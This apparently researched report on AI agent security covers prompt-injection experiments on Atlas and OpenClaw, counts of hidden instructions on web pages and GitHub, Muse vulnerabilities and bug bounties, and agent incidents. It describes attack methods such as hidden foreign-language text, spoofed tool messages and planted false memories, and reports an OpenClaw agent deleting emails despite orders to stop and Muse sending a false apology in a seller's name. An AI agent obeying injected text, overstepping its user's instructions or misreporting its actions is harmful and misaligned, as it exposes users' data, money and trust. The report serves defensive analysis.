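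Also in August, the security company Zenity presented attacks on browsers with built-in agents, as Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes. The researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account, which the agent followed. The message invited each contact to sign up too, so the attack could spread from one user to the next. The attack worked only if the user had logged in to WhatsApp in the browser.

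Atlas had the strongest protection of the browsers Zenity tested, and the researchers had to combine several tricks to get past it. They wrote the hidden text in a language other than English, which Atlas's filters did not cover, and told the agent that it was in a test with fake users. OpenAI's safeguards still stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it. The assistant did so without having to be tricked.

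Zenity had told OpenAI about its findings in January, before the August talk. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas since then and that prompt injection remained an area of active research. An attack presented in August may therefore no longer work on the version people were using that month.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is just under 10% with ten attempts and about 95% with 300.

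The attack success rate a developer publishes for a model therefore means little without the number of attempts testers were allowed. It also matters whether they could change their approach after each failure, because real attempts are rarely independent.

Repeating an attack doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. A 1% success rate could mean that one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picked one wording at random and sent it 100 times would still have only a 1% chance of success. Failed attempts can also make an agent more cautious. Before the impersonator changed his name, Ash had already refused his requests as suspicious and stopped cooperating with his account.

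Perhaps more often, it helps the attacker, who can learn from failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers pretended to be an agent's owner and failed before one of them found that a private channel would work. An attacker targeting OpenClaw can learn in private because the software is free. He can install a copy, test hundreds of messages on it and send the victim only the one that worked. That single message has a much better than 1% chance of succeeding, although the victim may use different settings or a different model.

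The most encouraging result so far comes from a public challenge. Willison (2026) reports that the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval let anyone email his OpenClaw test agent to try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal passwords, change its own files or run commands in response to an email. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, found the outcome surprising but wrote that it matched what he had been seeing.

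If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above 0.05% would have given a more than 95% chance of at least one leak in 6,000 attempts. At 0.05%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 5% chance of causing a leak. But the participants averaged only about three attempts each, so most had little opportunity to learn. The challenge also tested only whether the agent kept its secret, not whether it could still do useful work with the mail it received.

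### An unsolved weakness, or experts with easy targets

People who find these tests alarming can point out that attacks succeeded against models from four developers and against the best-protected browser in Zenity's study, and that none of the defences Wang and colleagues tried stopped every kind of attack. OpenAI itself describes prompt injection as a subject of continuing research, which suggests it does not consider the problem solved.

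Sceptics can reply that the researchers chose their targets and knew them well. *Your Agent, Their Asset* used attacks written by people with experience of running and attacking OpenClaw. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had few restrictions and talked to anyone on the server. In most of these tests the researchers delivered the hostile message themselves, so the results do not measure how often an ordinary user's agent receives one.

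Although these tests took expertise, they are a fair guide to what less skilled attackers may be able to do later, unless the developers fix the flaw first. Criminals can copy or buy an attack instead of inventing one. The people behind ClawHavoc, for example, used password-stealing malware that anyone can rent.

The objection about targets is stronger, as three of the studies show, all of which used Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw. The model withstood 6,000 emails from strangers when its instructions told it what it must never do in response to an email. In *Agents of Chaos*, it ran commands for people who chatted with it directly. When hostile requests came through a channel that owners use and planted something that a later request relied on, the attacks succeeded between 33% and 55% of the time. The attackers' access and the agents' instructions differed across these studies. An owner can control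 some of this, for example by deciding who may message the agent and which skills it has.

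## Hidden instructions found on the open web

How often an ordinary user's agent encounters hostile instructions depends on how often other people put them in web pages, emails and files. Several teams looked for such instructions in 2026. Most searched public web pages, which anyone can collect, whereas email is private.

### Google's search of public pages

On 23 April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums. The archive leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login.

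Google's researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's language model, Gemini, then assessed the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the surrounding page. Finally, people checked the results.

Many of the injections were pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners told assistants what to include in a summary, and some businesses told them to recommend the business over its rivals. Other site owners wanted to keep AI away from their sites, and one of them sent agents to a page that never finishes loading.

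Only a few injections tried to steal data, and the example Google showed was a site author's experiment. Some websites contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. In 2025, security researchers published more advanced methods of stealing data, but Google found no significant use of them.

Google found text on web pages written to mislead AI agents, but it did not report that any agent had obeyed. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, and attributed this warning to Google. SecurityWeek more accurately called the findings "attempts".

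### How common the text is

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, whereas Google did not say how many it found. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. These pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million websites, because some sites repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

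The team found more injections with two search services for internet-connected systems, which brought the total to 15,387. Some had more than one purpose.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify visitors that are AI | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
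| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Obtain secret information | 13 | Reveal the maker's standing instructions |

Most people who wrote these hidden instructions were trying to influence programs that collect web pages in bulk, and few had personal agents in mind. Nine of the 13 injections designed to extract secret information targeted only the AI's standing instructions. But the disruptive group included 157 injections with commands, some destructive, such as an order to delete a database.

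Site operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections, and most of the rest were in material such as job adverts. Only 220 were in comments and other visitor posts, the easiest way for a stranger to plant text on a trusted site. About half of all injections were in headers, the technical information a website sends along with a page, so an agent that reads only the page's text would not receive them.

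These figures are a lower limit because the search could miss injections in images, in languages other than English or in unusual wording, and Common Crawl would not include text that a site displays only to AI agents.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. Since the models could only write a summary, the test doesn't show whether an agent with access to a bank account would have moved money.

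### Pages that ask for money

Unit 42 published 12 examples in March, and several were more plainly criminal than Google's. One page advertised a fake discount on sunglasses and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. Others told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or sign up for a paid subscription.

Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively using prompt injection, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advert checker in real use. It rated the severity of each injection by its author's intent, so a hidden order to "delete your database" counted as critical whether or not any agent could carry it out.

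In Unit 42's monitoring data, 6.2% of the injections were meant to trigger unauthorised payments and 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Unit 42 did not publish the total number of injections, so these percentages could represent a few cases or thousands.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar finding from July, when the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Together, these reports are good evidence that some people are trying to rob agents' users, but they don't establish that anyone has succeeded.

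### Are incidents increasing?

Lynette Owens of TrendLife told CBS News in October that prompt injection incidents had increased and that criminals were getting better at hiding malicious code on websites. CBS News did not report what she was comparing with or who counted the incidents, and it is unclear what she meant by an incident. She could have meant a page with hostile text, an agent that followed it, or a person who lost money, and these need not increase together.

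Google's study offers some support. The researchers searched several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without the totals. A rise from 50 to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 would be harder to dismiss, unless a few sites had copied the same text onto many pages.

Google and the security company Forcepoint published their findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, although only eight pages in a million contained hidden instructions, and most of those were harmless to users.

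A newer study, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), found no clear increase in attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that an AI agent receives but a human visitor doesn't see. Strangers can file bug reports there that a project's agents then read. One report about a crash, for example, hid a request that the agent copy an access key to a place where it might leak.

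A search of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. The data include every new public bug report and proposed change from June to September 2026, so those months can be compared fairly.

| Month in 2026 | New items | Items with hidden text for AI | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 133 | 15 |
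| July | 22.0 million | 202 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 million | 364 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 million | 452 | 4 |

Hidden text for AI more than doubled as a share of new items, mainly because projects were leaving notes for their own agents. Attacks alone did not rise steeply, and one account posted 11 of June's 15 on a single day.

The count also depends on whether people review the software's results. Nakibly and Babo's software labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items that the software had put in a different category, for a total of 43. The software's count was about 24 times that total.

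Some evidence supports Owens's claim that criminals are becoming more skilful. Nine of the 43 GitHub attacks named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the project first. But six sent data to services that security researchers often use for tests, so some of those may have been tests. Nakibly and Babo tried the 43 attacks on five current models. Four followed the instructions in none of the attacks, and the fifth, a small, fast model, followed the instructions in eight.

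Owens may therefore be right that hostile text on the web has increased, at least if she is describing the same trend as Google. None of these studies measured whether more people are losing money or data to it.

### Attacks on agents and attacks with AI

Criminals also use AI as a tool, for example to write convincing phishing emails. Avoiding agents such as Muse or OpenClaw would not protect people from these emails. In an attack on an agent, the criminal deceives the victim's software rather than the victim, and can do so with a sentence typed by hand. A headline about "AI attacks" could refer to either kind, and an increase in one is not evidence of an increase in the other.

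Criminals' use of AI and attacks on AI agents can be connected. Google expects more prompt injection partly because criminals have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Those tools are for attacking agents, whether or not the criminals used AI to build them. But a count of AI-written phishing emails would not measure how many hostile instructions agents receive.

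### Estimating the number of victims

A simple formula shows how the different kinds of evidence fit together:

expected victims = users × outside items read per user × share of items carrying a working injection × chance that the agent obeys × chance that obeying causes loss

An outside item is any web page, email or file that someone other than the user wrote. A working injection is one that reaches the agent and contains an instruction that could harm the user if followed.

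The following figures are invented. Suppose an agent has 2.5 million users and reads 10,000 outside items a year for each of them, or 25 billion items. If one item in a million carries a working injection, the agent encounters 25,000 injections. If it obeys 1% of them, it carries out 250 hostile instructions. If 10% of those cause a loss, there are 25 victims a year.

If the share of items with a working injection rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, so does the number of victims, to 2,500. The table shows this result and the results for two measured rates of that share, with the other figures unchanged.

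| Share of items with a working injection | Source of the share | Expected victims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Invented | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | Invented | 25 |
| 1 in 3.3 million | Attacks on GitHub (Nakibly and Babo) | About 8 |
| 1 in 120 million | At most ten web pages that sought secret information (Khodayari and colleagues) | About 0.2 |

The rate of eight pages in a million would give about 200 victims, which is too high because the rate counts all injections, including harmless ones such as requests for random numbers. The last row is too low because it leaves out pages that ask for payments. Neither measured rate describes what personal agents read, which includes a lot of email.

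The formula can't yet predict the number of victims, because if each of the last three terms could be ten times higher or lower than the invented figure, the answer could be anywhere from 0.025 to 25,000. The formula is more useful for checking claims. For example, if malicious injections kept growing by 32% every three months, the rate Google found for one such period, they would roughly triple each year and take just over four years to increase a hundredfold.

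### What the average hides

In the invented example with 25 victims, the average user has a one in 100,000 chance of a loss in a year. But a user who receives one email with a working injection has a one in 1,000 chance of a loss from that email, 100 times the average risk for a year. If the attacker had first practised on a copy of the same agent and raised the chance that it obeys to 50%, that user's chance of a loss would be one in 20.

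An attacker who takes the trouble to email hidden instructions to someone's agent will choose a person worth robbing. Searches of the public web can't detect these attacks because the hostile text exists only in the victim's mailbox.

On 7 October, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the reader to open, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Hidden text in the email could make the reader's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the emails were.

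These attacks can work even if the assistant isn't allowed to spend money, because it misleads a person who is. Asking the user to approve each payment would not help much if the user already believed the assistant's summary.

Injections are also much more common where writers have something to gain and know that AI will read their text. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found them in about 1% of CVs, more than 1,000 times the rate on web pages. Most of these applicants are presumably trying to get hired, not steal passwords, but a recruiter's agent still encounters far more hidden instructions than the average agent.

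Losses could also arrive suddenly, which the average doesn't show. Users of a hosted agent share much the same model and defences, so an attack that works on one user may work on many others. In the invented example, agents meet 25,000 working injections in a year. A criminal who emailed one to each of the 2.5 million users would cause the hundredfold increase with a single mailing. Spam filters would probably stop many of these emails, and the maker could block the rest once it noticed, but some users might already have lost money.

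A long period without losses is only limited reassurance. An attack that harmed 2,500 people once a century would average 25 victims a year, but 99 of the 100 years would have none.

### Acting before losses appear

Khodayari and colleagues argue that prompt injection already deserves attention, though they don't consider it a dominant threat. Most of the injections they found were fixed text, and they think later ones may be tailored to particular agents. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

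Hostile text can also remain in place until a weaker agent reads it. In November, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online and unchanged, including some in bug reports that the projects had closed. A company that installs a cheaper model next year could expose it to all 34. Removing hidden comments from the text is a simple precaution, and when Nakibly and Babo did so, none of the five models carried out an attack. Removing every hidden comment would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders have hidden.

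A sceptic can reply that the same reasoning would justify any warning, since people can always say that an attack could happen, that victims may not have noticed and that the danger is about to grow. The lack of victims can't support a warning if no result could count against it.

This is a fair objection to warnings based only on what is possible. Warnings about prompt injection have stronger support, because researchers have made it work on real products and other people have put hostile instructions online. But this evidence doesn't show how much inconvenience users should accept to prevent such attacks.

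If each of the 25 hypothetical victims lost $2,000, the total would be $50,000 a year, or two cents for each of the 2.5 million users. That would justify removing hidden text automatically, but not asking users to give up a useful product. With 2,500 victims, the cost would be $2 per user, which would justify more interruptions but probably still not a ban. Stricter limits would make sense for someone who handles a company's payments, because a single loss could be much larger and a targeted email is more likely.

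Companies that run hosted agents are in the best position to replace the invented figures. They could count the items their agents read, the hostile instructions their filters stop and the attacks that get through.

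## Security flaws in Meta's Muse

The most detailed figures Meta has released about Muse's security are counts of flaws, not attacks. Outside researchers have described other flaws in Muse, and journalists have learned of more from Meta's internal documents.

### How Muse is built to contain a misled agent

Each Muse user's virtual machine holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for every service the user has connected. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the agent runs in its own compartment on this machine and that the credentials are stored separately, outside the compartment. Sentinel, the program that vets whatever is sent out, runs on the same machine, but Meta (2026) says it is "kept apart from Muse at the system level".

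If a user asks Muse to send an email, Muse can only propose the action. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. It can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. Sentinel adds the real access key as an approved request leaves the machine, so Muse never holds the key. Axios reports that a user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For purchases, Muse can use a single-use card number.

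If a hostile email misleads the agent, the compartment should keep the agent from reaching the stored credentials. If an attacker takes over the whole virtual machine, the boundary around it should still protect other users. The Muse apps on a user's phone or computer are outside both boundaries.

Meta put off the release in April to make Muse more secure, according to Reuters journalist Katie Paul. At the September launch, Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told her the extra work had allowed the product to "hit the minimum bar" for public use. He added that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake.

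UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* relays 404 Media's finding that Meta's engineers had discovered several flaws in the boundary around the virtual machines. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out and read confidential Meta databases. Security teams worked nights and weekends on repairs, which continued until shortly before the launch. A source at Meta called the result hasty and poorly thought out, and said many leading engineers believed a major data breach was inevitable. Internal documents support the account of the flaws, but the prediction of a breach rests on one unnamed person's report of what colleagues think.

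### Wardle's flaw in the Mac app

Meta released a Mac app on 17 September, nine days after the launch. With the user's permission, it can read local files, messages, notes and calendars, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. Gruber (2026) points out in *I'll Wait* that Apple's Mac App Store rarely accepts apps with this much control over a computer, so people have to download Meta's app from the web. The iPhone app has to stay within Apple's sandbox.

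On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a former employee of the US National Security Agency who founded the Mac security organisation Objective-See, published a way to hijack Muse's Mac app. Meta's developers had left in a hidden setting that controlled where the app sent the user's voice for transcription. Any program already running on the Mac could change this setting without special permission, and macOS gave no warning, according to Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026). An attacker who changed the setting to their own server would receive the user's dictation and the token that gave access to the user's Muse account.

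The token let the attacker read past chats and control Muse. Xakep's *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026) describes how Wardle used Muse to save malicious files on the Mac and take pictures with its camera. He could also reach other devices on the account. He obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona, started a search for nearby Bluetooth devices and listed the commands available for a smart home.

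All of this required the attacker to run code on the victim's Mac first. David Singleton, an engineer at Meta, therefore called the flaw a local privilege escalation, and Meta said the practical risk was low. Wardle agreed that the attacker had to run code first, but thought criminals could easily manage this by persuading someone to paste a command into the Mac's terminal, which is how the ClawHavoc skills infected Macs.

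Malware in that position can steal saved passwords whether or not Muse is installed. But macOS makes a program ask before it uses the camera or the user's location. Wardle left that protection intact and instead made Muse use permissions the user had already granted it, so the malware needed none of its own. This is a clear case of a confused deputy.

The flaw was an ordinary software mistake in the Mac app, unrelated to how a language model reads text. According to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*, Wardle criticised the app's design for allowing changes to an undocumented setting and for sending speech to the cloud even though recent Macs can transcribe it themselves.

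Columbus correctly notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud, but the attacker didn't need to defeat them. Those protections mainly guard against the agent being misled, and an attacker with the user's stolen token gives orders as the user. If Muse asks for approval in the chat, the attacker could presumably grant it.

Meta removed the setting from the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix early on 22 September. He had published his demonstration a few hours before the fix, so attackers could have copied it in that time. Neither he nor Meta reported a victim. However, in calling the risk low, Meta referred to what an attack would require and did not say that it had looked for attacks and found none.

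Some of the coverage was misleading. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, written for the antivirus company Malwarebytes, summarised the problem as a simple terminal command that can hijack Muse, but the summary omitted that the attacker has to get the command to run on the victim's Mac. About six hours after Wardle confirmed a fix, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Meta had yet to issue one. Tech Times' *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) had "Ultimate Backdoor" in its headline but stated directly below that the attacker needs existing access to the Mac.

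Nobody has published the number of people who had the vulnerable app. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days. Infobae reported this as 2.5 million users of the Mac version, which had existed for only four of those days. Neither this estimate nor a later one of 2.8 million downloads in two weeks measures how many people were at risk, because many of the downloads were for phones, which this flaw did not affect, and an app-store estimate may leave out a Mac app that people download from the web. Still, Muse was popular enough to have been the top iPhone app for a week by 25 September, which Gruber attributed partly to heavy promotion on Instagram and Facebook.

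### What Meta paid researchers to find

Meta pays bounties to outside researchers who report flaws. On 2 November it disclosed that it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings in Muse, out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. By comparison, Meta (2025) reported paying just over $4 million that year for flaws across all its products.

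Meta described five of the findings, which account for $531,000 of the total. The other 59 earned about $11,000 each on average.

| Award | What the attacker used | Layer that failed |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | A request from outside Meta | Authentication check in a cloud service |
| $90,000 | A web page that Muse read | The model and the safeguards on its actions |
| $90,000 | Specially formatted text | Filter that hides one-time passcodes in email |
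| $50,000 | A malicious app on the user's phone | Muse's Android app |
| $1,000 | Access to the user's Mac | Automatic updater in the Mac app |

The $300,000 award matches the top amount on Meta's published general scale, an amount set for flaws such as one that lets an attacker run code remotely on a mobile device. The researcher found the flaw about four months before Muse's launch. One of Meta's services trusted any request that carried a certain label, because only a local relay was supposed to add it. After Meta moved the system and introduced a second relay, requests from outside carried the label too. The researcher could read conversations and obtain access tokens on virtual machines that Meta's staff were using to test Muse.

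This was an ordinary mistake, similar to the reverse-proxy problem that left some OpenClaw installations open. Meta shut down the service and stopped assuming that internal requests were trustworthy. The timing supports Meta's decision to delay, because if Muse had gone on sale in April and Meta had later made the same mistake, the exposed conversations would have been customers'. eWEEK notes that Meta did not disclose how many machines were exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them.

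One of the $90,000 awards was for a prompt injection, a flaw specific to agents. A web page imitated the messages that Muse's browsing tool sends to the model, and Muse carried out actions that its safeguards should have blocked. The attacker only had to publish the page and get Muse to read it. Meta says its classifiers now detect this attack and 100 variations of it, but it has not published an independent check of that result or said how often the classifiers flag harmless pages. Attackers would also look for variations that Meta had not tried.

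Many services email a one-time passcode when someone signs in or resets a password, so an agent that can read a user's mail could help a thief get into the user's other accounts. Meta's filter removes these codes, but codes with certain formatting got past it. Filters often have this weakness, and OpenClaw's command filter failed in a similar way, but Muse needs a passcode filter only because an agent reads the mail.

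Meta's payments for security flaws also reflect how it ranks attackers. It paid only $1,000 for the flaw in the Mac updater, where the attacker already had access to the computer, as in Wardle's attack. This fits Meta's view that such flaws pose little risk, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because Meta sets the payments.

Meta says it has fixed all five flaws. eWEEK concludes only that the disclosure "does not establish a compromise of production users", which leaves open whether anyone used the flaws against customers.

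### From a web page to the stored passwords

Another bounty report became public in September through a leak. It described how an attacker could reach a user's virtual machine, including emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The user first had to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then select "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Meta initially rated the problem SEV-2 on its internal severity scale. A spokesperson later said this was a mistake and that the company had lowered it to SEV-3, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*.

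Meta responded by making the warning more prominent. This may help people who read it, but not those who approve by reflex.

Security researchers at NebuSec found an attack that displayed no prompt. They described it in November, after Meta had fixed the flaws. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains how they combined several weaknesses.

Muse uses Chromium, the software Chrome is based on, to turn web pages into PDFs. NebuSec got Muse to export a malicious page, and a browser flaw let the page run code inside the agent's compartment. The researchers then sent the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server by exploiting a weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests. They could also alter the conversations and memories, so a real attacker could have left false memories behind. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, false memories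 made OpenClaw far more likely to carry out harmful requests.

TechRadar describes the weakness in Sentinel as "previously discovered" but does not say who discovered it or when. NebuSec may have found it earlier, or it may have been a known problem that Meta had been slow to fix.

The user's passwords were still out of reach in their separate store. To get to them, NebuSec attacked the Linux kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system, with the help of software that generates attack code automatically. This gave the researchers complete control of the machine, so they could access the stored credentials and bypass Sentinel. Meta had separated the agent, the credentials and Sentinel from one another but kept all three on one machine, so control of that machine exposed them all.

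The boundary around the virtual machine was the only layer that did not fail. NebuSec did not reach the shared server underneath it or any other user's machine. This is somewhat reassuring, since Meta had found flaws in that boundary before the launch, but it does not prove that an escape is impossible.

The flaws in the chain were all ordinary flaws in a browser, a traffic filter and an operating system. Any online service that opens strangers' pages in a browser faces similar attacks. Muse is different because it opens pages as part of its work, possibly while the user is doing something else, and because a successful attacker finds the credentials for many accounts in one place.

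NebuSec said that it tested the attack only in a laboratory and that Meta fixed every flaw before publication. TechRadar found no reports of real attacks and thought there would probably never be any, since Meta had fixed the flaws on its own servers. That expectation is reasonable for the future, but it doesn't cover the time before the fixes. El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* notes that Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes and that it is unknown whether anyone's data was accessed before them.

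### Do the flaws confirm the warnings?

The security firms warned that an agent's access would make any failure serious, and Wardle's and NebuSec's findings support this. Wardle needed only one flaw in the Mac app, while NebuSec had to combine several, but both attacks could give access to much of what a victim had connected to Muse. Gruber makes a similar argument without referring to flaws. He would not let a stranger use his Mac for even a minute, so he sees no reason to let an agent use it all day.

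The findings give less support to the firms' main worry, that attackers would use text to mislead the model. Of the flaws described here, only the imitation of the browsing tool clearly depended on such text. OpenClaw's advisories show a similar pattern. However, Meta chose which five of its 64 findings to describe, and the others could include more prompt injections.

Most of the flaws were ordinary, which is partly good news because programmers know how to fix them. Meta can also fix its cloud for every user at once, whereas most of the OpenClaw installations that SecurityScorecard found in February lacked the late-January fixes. People who think the process works can also cite Meta's decisions to delay the product, pay researchers well and remove Wardle's setting within a day.

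But the number of flaws repaired does not show how many remain. The 64 found could be most of Muse's flaws, or there could be many more. One way to estimate the total is to compare what independent researchers find. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and five are the same. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it has found about a quarter of all the flaws. Its 15 flaws would then imply a total of about 60 (20 × 15 / 5). The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 would remain.

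This estimate would probably be too low, because researchers tend to look in the same places and find the same easy flaws. Still, it would be more informative than the number of awards. Meta could make the estimate by counting how many of the 630 submissions reported a flaw someone else had already found.

New flaws also appear as the product changes. The $300,000 flaw came from moving a system, so Muse could have passed a security test before the move. Paul reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40% from the previous year because of a surge in AI-assisted coding and problems with agents, and that time spent dealing with them had risen 70%. These figures cover the whole company, not just Muse, but they are a reason to doubt that repairs will steadily reduce the number of flaws.

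### What the absence of known attacks is worth

The argument that the process works depends on Meta having found the flaws before criminals did. Nobody has reported a real attack using any of them. How reassuring this is depends on whether Meta would have noticed an attack and told the public.

Meta gives each user a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. An attacker with a stolen token might leave unfamiliar requests in that record, but the user would have to look for them. NebuSec's attack would have been harder to notice, since it could alter the conversation history and bypass the program that vets outgoing traffic. Employers are in a worse position. Columbus found no central record for a company's security team, and tools that monitor only the more usual way of connecting apps can miss an access key that an employee gives Muse.

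Meta has promised a version of Muse, due later in 2026, that will encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. This would prevent Meta's staff from reading a user's data, but it would presumably also leave them with less evidence when investigating a suspected theft.

Meta's record on disclosure is mixed. It described an embarrassing authentication flaw that had exposed its own employees' test machines, when it could have announced only the total it had paid. But journalists revealed the flaws in the virtual-machine boundary and the SEV-2 report after obtaining internal documents, and Meta did not publicly acknowledge NebuSec's findings. The absence of known victims would be stronger evidence if Meta said how far back its records go and whether it had searched them for signs of each attack.

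Private information has also become public without any of these attacks. According to eWEEK, Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable.

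## Agents that acted without permission

An agent can read private messages, spend its user's money or delete mail even when no outsider has tried to mislead it. It may misunderstand or lose track of an instruction, or use a permission that covers more than the user realised. Some agents have also given false accounts of what they did. Filters against hostile text don't prevent these problems, and a safeguard against one of them may be useless against another.

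### An instruction lost in a long conversation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, in which she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

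Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter version. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the shorter version no longer contained her instruction.

This explains why the agent did not wait for approval, but not why it ignored her messages to stop or why it decided to delete anything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, though she said she might have missed something. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she added this inbox. If the shorter version kept the archiving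 job but dropped her condition, the agent would have had a reason to clear the new inbox too, but this is a guess.

Reports differ on how many of the Meta AI director's emails the OpenClaw agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200. Windows Central reported hundreds, as did the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building an Encrypted Chatbot After AI Agents Went Rogue* reported that she lost all her emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete some.

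The posts that Willison and Windows Central quote give no number. Gizmodo's version is the least likely, because one command in the screenshot targeted mail older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. That command moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so Yue may have recovered it. The screenshot is good evidence that the agent acted against her orders, but it doesn't show that she permanently lost anything.

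Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. The saved rule should last longer than an instruction given in the chat, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow. A limit that other software enforces is more dependable. For example, the connection to the mailbox could let the agent read mail but not delete it. Yue also needed a way to shut the agent down from her phone, where she could only send it another message.

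### The Marketplace sale

Matt Robb, the YouTuber whose address Muse gave to buyers on Facebook Marketplace, had listed a keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from his screenshots. Muse arranged a pickup with a buyer named Usman, who reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, Usman received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb said he learned of the sale only late that night, when Muse told him it had gone wrong.

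Usman told the Guardian much the same story, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), so the account doesn't depend on Robb alone. Usman had brought his wife and daughter and thought the whole time that he was talking to Robb. Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name, claiming that Robb "got tied up".

Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never let Muse share it. However, he had selected "allow always" when Muse asked to share it, without realising that this would cover every buyer. A narrower option, such as permission for one buyer at a time, would have suited him better.

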